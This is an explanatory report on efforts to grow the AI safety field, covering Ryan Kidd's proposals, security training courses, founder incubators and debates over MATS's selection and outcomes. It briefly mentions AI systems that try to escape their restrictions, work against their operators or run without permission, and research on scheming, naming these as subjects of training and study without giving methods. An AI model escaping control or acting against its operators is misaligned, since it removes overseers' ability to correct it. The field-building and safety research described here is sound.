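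Open Philanthropy ran a contest in 2023 for written arguments on worldviews about AI. Kidd later asked Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, how to run a contest for plans that would work if advanced AI arrived soon. Hobbhahn suggested a panel of about five experts, two of whom would give each entry a first reading of five to ten minutes. Kidd was tempted to set this up himself and thought it "could be a weekend project". Peter Gebauer then sought funding for a similar contest in *Contest for better AGI safety plans*, with Kidd as an advisor and a middle budget option of about $100,000. Entrants need the same kind of reasoning in a contest like this as they did for ELK, but it is much harder to tell when somebody has won, because a breaker can find a hole in any plan for the whole of AI safety.

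### Critiques and worldview investigations

Kidd proposed hackathons in which machine-learning experts would critique alignment papers. His model was "ML Systems Will Have Weird Failure Modes" by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, which took up the concerns of an influential alignment paper by Hubinger and colleagues. Kidd did not think Apart's events filled this gap.

Some critiques have come from academics instead, including the comparison with ape language. In October 2026, the Center for Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence in Copenhagen hosted the *1st Critical AI Safety Workshop* for scholars who "characterize, map, and critique" the field. It invited scholars from different disciplines, so it may have attracted fewer machine-learning experts than Kidd had in mind. Written critiques by such experts still seem scarce, and a weekend event would be a cheap way to get more.

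Kidd also proposed an organization to supplement Open Philanthropy's worldview investigations team, as GCP supplements other organizations. The team investigated big questions that affect how a funder should spend its money, such as when transformative AI might arrive. Kidd later credited Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, with filling this role ("Rethink Priorities are doing this!"), but he did not say which of its projects he meant. His analogy makes this hard to check, because GCP draws people into the field while a worldview team answers research questions, and the new organization could have done either.

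The research side was still in demand in 2025. In *Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on*, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, writing in a personal capacity, asked for experts to maintain "living literature reviews", which are up-to-date summaries of questions such as how good the evidence for scheming is.

### Recruiting established researchers

Kidd suggested attracting established machine-learning researchers with benchmarks, prizes and money for large computing projects. One commenter in 2022 thought this was risky and needed a lot of oversight, because "clumsy, arrogant presentations" of the arguments were putting academics off. Saphra's account supports this. She told Transformer that academics used to view the field with the suspicion people feel toward someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

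Benchmarks and computing grants may avoid some of that suspicion, because researchers can use them without accepting a whole worldview. CAIS still runs workshops, competitions and fellowships for the research community. Kidd wrote that a grant from the US National Science Foundation "addresses this" need for computing money.

AI companies now also pay for much of this kind of work. Anthropic's fellows program has had more than 200 participants since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published research from it. OpenAI's first listed fellowship cohort for 2026 runs from September to February and provides a stipend, mentorship, computing support and credits for using its models, according to AI Safety Tracker's *OpenAI Safety Fellowship 2026*. Established researchers can also enter the field through the Bridge track of MATS's residency.

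The company programs may not provide the skeptical vetting that Kidd wanted for such projects. Anthropic's fellows work on questions that the company considers a priority. Its safety staff may choose well, but they work for a business that sells AI, and an outside panel would be freer to reject a project that mainly helped the product.

### Recruiting security specialists

Kidd named several projects that partly met his proposal on security. Palisade Research ran the AI Security Forum, but it was not quite the hiring pipeline he had envisaged. He thought an AI security initiative at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity "probably fulfills this role", though he wanted more organizations to join it. He called a book club on information security a good start. The forum brings specialists together, but a conference does not by itself train people or find them jobs. The schedule of the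 AI Security Forum (2025) included sessions on verifying what a computing cluster is doing and on building tests of AI systems' hacking abilities.

Funders still saw a gap in 2025. The first project in *Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on* was a program for security engineers with a few years' experience. It would teach them how to protect model weights (the files that contain a trained AI system) from well-resourced thieves, and how to find work in the field. The list suggested a six-week, part-time discussion group, possibly with mentors, as at MATS.

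In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Chaver of Coefficient Giving estimated that about 120 people had done significant work on five neglected problems, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 people working full-time. The problems include stopping the theft of models and detecting AI systems that run without permission. The greatest need was for mid-career engineers from AI companies, large cloud providers or national security. Chaver sent interested people to Heron, which gives career advice to security specialists, a service close to what Kidd had asked for.

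Heron has since added training. The *Heron AI Security Fellowship* lasts four months, is mostly remote and takes 8 to 30 hours a week, so people can keep their jobs. Fellows need a strong background in cybersecurity or cryptography but no AI experience. They work in small teams with expert advisors and receive $1,000 to $2,000 for each stage they complete. The application form, Apart Research's *Heron AI Security Fellowship*, shows that Apart helps to run the program. Anthropic's fellowship, which pays $3,850 a week in the United States and provides about $15,000 a month for computing, has a full-time security track.

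The AI Security Bootcamp (AISB) is shorter and aimed at more senior people. It first ran in London in August 2025. Its organizers planned a second course, lasting seven days, in Singapore in April 2026 for people with at least five years of hands-on security work. Participants would practice attacking and defending AI systems, and study how to protect data centers and contain an AI that tries to escape its restrictions. Heron's head of cybersecurity helped lead it.

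The Singapore course had only 10 to 12 places, but if everyone who took it moved into the work on Chaver's list, one class would increase the number of contributors by almost a tenth. Low pay may deter many of them. The grantmaker who wanted a training program in 2025 had heard that security jobs outside the AI companies were especially hard to fill because they offered much lower salaries.

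## What did Kidd want later, and does growing the field help?

When a reader asked about the list nearly two years later, Kidd said he didn't think he would change it, but that his "priorities have shifted". Many of the projects already existed by then. In his later writing, he mainly wants more founders of new organizations and a field 10 to 100 times its current size. Both aims drew objections, some from people who know MATS well.

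### The case for founders

Kidd made the full argument in November 2025 in *AI safety undervalues founders*, a LessWrong essay he wrote with ChatGPT. He warned that it was a set of "hot takes" with limited support and that, as a founder, he had a conflict of interest.

Kidd argued that someone who starts a training program or research organization can add more to the field than a single new researcher, because they can recruit, train and employ many people. Applications from prospective MATS mentors were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and applications from fellows by a factor of 1.8, while the number of working researchers was growing by a factor of only 1.25. He concluded that the field's growth was limited mainly by a shortage of training programs and founders.

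In 2022, SERI had said the same of mentor time. MATS accepted every mentor who applied that summer, but only 27% of those who applied for the winter 2026 program, so it no longer lacks volunteers. The growth figures are less reliable. The original version of *AI safety undervalues founders* reported that mentor applications were growing 1.5 times a year and fellow applications faster, but in the revised figures mentor applications grow faster. Transformer reported that MATS applications rose roughly twentyfold over three years, or about 2.7 times a year. On any of these figures, applications are growing faster than jobs, but some of the rise may come from publicity rather than from more people who could do the work well.

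Kidd also thinks incentives push people away from founding. Research roles often bring higher status, better pay and easier access to the offices where grantmakers spend time. Many of the field's successful founders, such as Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, lead research themselves, and 80,000 Hours rarely features people who run training programs. A Redwood Research executive agreed in the comments that people undervalue work like Kidd's, and that this makes it harder for MATS to hire. But the executive thought the head of a research organization should spend a lot of time on research, since that is what it produces.

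The other part of Kidd's explanation is that funders are cautious. Grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of new organizations, so founders have less reason to expect support for ambitious projects. Kidd mentions an influential 2022 memo that argued against building a mass movement because it would dilute the field's quality. AI companies then grew two- to threefold a year, apparently without worrying about dilution.

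His remedies are mostly about status and introductions:

- Podcasts should interview more founders, and careers advisors should treat founding as a standard career path.
- Funders should invite proposals for new organizations and give examples of ones they want.
- Shared offices should hold events for aspiring founders.
- Training programs should introduce founders to advisors, investors and fiscal sponsors.

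Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, held a workshop in the winter of 2021–22. Kidd thinks he would have struggled without it to make the contacts that let MATS grow, and he cites this in reply to the objection that great founders succeed without help.

### Where founders can get help

Catalyze Impact ran a pilot incubator in London in the winter of 2024–25. Catalyze listed eleven organizations that took part, both nonprofits and companies, and said that several had already received initial funding. They had little in common beyond an interest in AI safety:

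- TamperSec was building a secure box for AI servers that erases a secret key if someone tampers with the hardware. It could use up to $2 million.
- Luthien wanted to turn research on AI control, meaning safeguards that should hold even if an AI works against its operators, into software that companies can use.
- Anchor Research was testing whether AI agents stay within their limits when they run for days or weeks. It sought $50,000 to $200,000.
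- More Light was protecting people who speak out against AI companies from the inside.
- Netholabs was recording the brains of mice as a step toward emulating whole brains.

By the following November, Kidd was counting TamperSec among the AI security startups with venture capital behind them.

He also credits Halcyon Futures with helping launch at least seven organizations, including Goodfire, an interpretability company. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, was "actively excited" about two of the seven, quite negative about one and neutral or unsure about the rest. Kidd's other suggestions include Seldon Lab and the incubator at Constellation, a research hub in Berkeley. His endorsements of Halcyon and Catalyze aren't independent, because he has advised Halcyon since 2025 and joined Catalyze's board in 2026.

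MATS's standard fellowship for Winter 2027 includes a Founding and Field-Building track for people who want to launch new AI safety initiatives. The track is shorter than the Residency's Incubation track. One commenter on Kidd's essay wondered whether founding was still undervalued, given how much was now available.

### How fast the field would have to grow

Kidd's goal is for the field to grow 10 to 100 times in eight years. Growth compounds, so a small change in the yearly rate makes a large difference to the result:

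| Growth per year | Growth over eight years |
|---|---|
| 1.25 times (Kidd's current figure) | about 6 times |
| 1.33 times | 10 times |
| 1.5 times | about 26 times |
| 1.78 times | 100 times |

The lower end of the goal is therefore fairly close to the current trend, which would reach a tenfold increase in a little over ten years. The upper end would take more than twenty years at that rate.

Kidd gave the 1.25 figure alongside MATS's own application data, so it may not describe the whole field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counted 489 full-time staff in governance, policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, at 45 organizations. Growth there sped up around 2023, but a straight line still fits the data from 2010 to 2025 well. If that part of the field adds a similar number of people each year, its percentage growth will slow as it gets larger.

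In an earlier comment, Kidd had estimated how many people the field needs. He assumed that making advanced AI safe is as hard as the Apollo program, which he put at 90,000 scientists and engineers working for nine years, or 810,000 person-years. He also assumed that AI assistants would make each safety researcher 30 times as productive, which reduces the total to 27,000 person-years. He allowed three years for the work, an estimate of the time between AI that can do 20% of human work and AI that can do all of it. Finishing in that time would take 9,000 people.

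About 600 people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, so 9,000 would be 15 times as many. To reach that in eight years, the field would have to grow by about 40% a year.

Each input changes the answer in direct proportion. With a tenfold speed-up instead of thirtyfold, the field would need 27,000 people. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, thought the calculation "too wacky to be that informative". Kidd had taken the speed-up and the three years from different forecasters, and Shlegeris thought their predictions were inconsistent. He also saw no reason to treat the arrival of AI that can do everything as the deadline for solving alignment, or to use Apollo as the measure of difficulty.

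*There should be more AI safety orgs* also compared the field with Apollo, using the program's entire workforce of 400,000, and concluded that the field should grow about a thousandfold. *How hard a problem is alignment* rated alignment as probably easier than Apollo and perhaps 10% to 20% done, but still recommended more than doubling the field's growth rate. These conclusions differ so much that the comparison can support almost any growth target above the current trend.

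Another commenter, Garrett Baker, objected that some research has to happen in sequence, just as nine pregnant women can't produce a baby in a month. If sequential work is the bottleneck, the field should accept slower growth in exchange for better researchers. Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, had also worried that existing teams might not have enough time to work step by step, but he concluded that more teams should pursue approaches that would fail for different reasons. Extra teams help when the approaches are independent, but they can't build on a result that nobody has produced yet.

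### What MATS's numbers measure

MATS is the best available test of whether programs like those on Kidd's list work. MATS reports 631 alumni and more than 215 publications, with over 17,000 citations. Of the alumni who finished before 2026, 75% work in AI safety or security. In an earlier count of alumni who finished before 2025, the figure was 80%, but the groups differ, so this is not necessarily a decline.

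Ten percent of alumni have co-founded an active AI safety startup, and alumni have started more than 30 initiatives in all. Kidd says he did little to encourage this beyond giving a short talk in each program and inviting interested fellows to speak to him. He expects most of the founders already wanted to start something.

The same doubt applies to the other results, because MATS selects people who were likely to do well anyway. Kidd has written that even many rejected applicants are "very proficient researchers or engineers", some with experience in AI safety. He says MATS emphasizes speeding up such people's careers over converting newcomers. If so, the share who end up in safety jobs is a poor measure of success. It would be more useful to know how much sooner they got those jobs, or how much better their work was, because of MATS.

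In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. But people are not very good at judging what they would have done otherwise, and the 78% includes those who said only "possibly".

MATS could get better evidence by comparing the outcomes of applicants who narrowly missed a place with those of fellows who narrowly got one. Kidd has suggested a different study that would follow participants from several programs over time. He would bet that SPAR's participants, about 300 in one recent round, have much less research impact on average than MATS fellows. But SPAR accepts about three times as many people as MATS, so a difference in outcomes could come from selection as easily as from training.

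### Gaming the selection

Kidd writes that he doesn't really understand the worry about dilution. He argues that if outreach brings in weaker people, funders and selective programs can turn them away, and forums can moderate more strictly.

Habryka disagreed. He argued that people who believe they deserve a place learn to imitate whatever selectors look for, which makes every signal of quality less reliable. He also expected some of them to press the field to lower its standards, as he thinks has happened at elite universities. Kidd replied that he had felt little pressure from rejected applicants, and that MATS had raised its standards in every program for four years.

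Habryka was astonished. He thought the quality of the median fellow had fallen continuously over the last few cohorts, and that half of them "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk" by the end. Kidd replied that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3% in the summer of 2025 (about 7% of those who completed every stage), and that mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on CodeSignal, a programming test, had all risen.

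The fall in the acceptance rate is weak evidence either way. It shows that more people want to get in, which Habryka would also expect if more of them were gaming the process. Mentors' ratings are better evidence, but Habryka suspected they had risen because MATS now had more mentors who mainly wanted machine-learning skill. Kidd said this was "basically correct" and a good thing. The two disagree more about which qualities the field needs than about how fellows have changed.

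Someone who had attended both the fourth and eighth MATS programs said the earlier cohort had more very impressive people and more very incompetent ones, and that average quality had perhaps slipped a little since. A few fellows in the later cohort seemed never to have thought about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it. Another commenter attributed the change to people who had cared about AI safety for years applying to the first programs, which left fewer of them for later, larger cohorts.

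Kidd disputes Habryka's "half" and says that MATS has repeatedly tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but attendance was low. He also expects mentors to care more about strategic knowledge as AI takes over the work of running experiments. Because MATS is training people for the years ahead, that is a reason to give programming tests less weight now. A commenter proposed asking applicants to explain the basic arguments for AI risk without internet access. People could study for such a test, but it would at least show whether Habryka's estimate is roughly right.

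Selection at the later stages can't fix everything because, as one commenter pointed out, people learn from their peers long before they apply to MATS. If local groups fill up with weaker members, promising beginners learn less from their peers, and good applicants are easier to overlook in a larger pool.

### Whose research gets support

One critic accused MATS of dropping nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment and replacing them with people who worked on "useless but easy" problems. The critic thought multiplier effects are easy to overestimate because recruits drift toward work that is easier to finish.

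Kidd replied that the complaint concerned two mentors who already had a lot of support from PIBBSS, another research program, and that one of them seemed to want an engineering assistant rather than a fellow. He called the decision tough and said MATS based it partly on feedback from past fellows and advice from a committee that included experts in the mentors' field. The critic admitted not knowing the details and called MATS the most impressively well-run organization they had encountered, but still thought it shouldn't leave such judgments to a committee.

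Outsiders can't easily check the committee's judgment. Kidd has said MATS keeps its advisors' names private so they will rate mentors honestly, as in anonymous peer review. Habryka suggested letting advisors choose to be named, as another funder does. Even a few names would help readers judge whether the committee leans toward one kind of research.

A MATS mentor made a related criticism, that most fellows' projects at a recent showcase seemed shallow. The mentor blamed career incentives, because fellows need something to show after three months even if the mentor would rather they spent the time thinking. For the next cohort, this mentor chose people who seemed happy to do that. Extensions may reduce this pressure, and Kidd said that 75% of fellows in one recent program had received one.

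### Recruits who join AI companies

From 2018 to 2020, one commenter helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit people at workshops. The commenter's clearest success was a participant who arrived uninterested in AI safety and left planning to work on it. A few months later, that person took a job at OpenAI making AI more capable. The commenter thought the workshops had probably done some good overall, but warned that a recruiter has little control over what people do once they become interested in AI.

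This is the fear behind the 2022 argument about vetting. Kidd estimated that only about 2% of MATS alumni work on capabilities at the leading AI companies. Kidd also noted that counting two more alumni, who replied too late for the 2024 survey, would raise the survey's figure to three in 74, or 4%.

The bigger disagreement is about the 22% of alumni who work on safety at for-profit companies. Kidd counts their work as useful. Habryka thinks that safety staff at the leading companies have achieved little, and that their presence has pressured many people to understate the danger. If he is right, a large part of what MATS counts as success does harm. A placement survey can't settle this, because Kidd and Habryka agree on where the alumni work.

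Another commenter worried that AI companies and one large funder have too much influence over what new organizations do. An ordinary startup learns from its customers whether it is useful, but an AI safety nonprofit mostly hears from funders, AI companies and its social circle in the Bay Area. Kidd agreed this was a risk. To counter it, MATS picks some mentors for diversity and requires people to declare conflicts of interest.

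### Founders without experience

A researcher whom Kidd had recruited as a mentor opposed encouraging junior people to found organizations, because founders constantly have to make hard judgments without a mentor to defer to, and often never find out that they were wrong. The researcher struggled to think of a successful AI safety organization that had started without at least one highly experienced co-founder.

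Kidd answered that people learn to found organizations best by doing it, and reminded the mentor that someone had once taken a chance on them too, when they had few papers and little mentoring experience. He agreed that strong researchers should lead research organizations, but thought advocacy groups, field-building groups and product companies might need less expertise. A reader objected that people who build a field also need to understand it.

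Cleo, another commenter, argued that AI safety founders should avoid risk. Investors in ordinary startups can back many bold ideas because they can lose only the money they invest, but a bad AI safety organization can do far more damage. Kidd thinks serious harm is rare, apart from cases such as a new frontier AI company or a toxic advocacy group. He knew of only two startups from the AI safety world that sell training data or environments to AI developers, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. Habryka replied that this business had only recently become profitable and offered to bet that many more such startups would follow.

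Incubators may also steer founders toward ideas that are already popular. One commenter thought pitching to funders and asking for feedback would produce "the 5th evals company", and that the best reason to found something is a problem others have missed. Kidd sees room for more evals companies, since only three or four AI safety organizations of a decent size test AI models. Working on a neglected problem is also riskier for a beginner, who is less able to tell whether others have missed it or tried it and given up.

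Both Kidd and the mentor who opposed him favor teams of people with complementary skills, such as an AI safety expert and someone who can run an organization. At least six of the eleven organizations in Catalyze's pilot listed only one founder.
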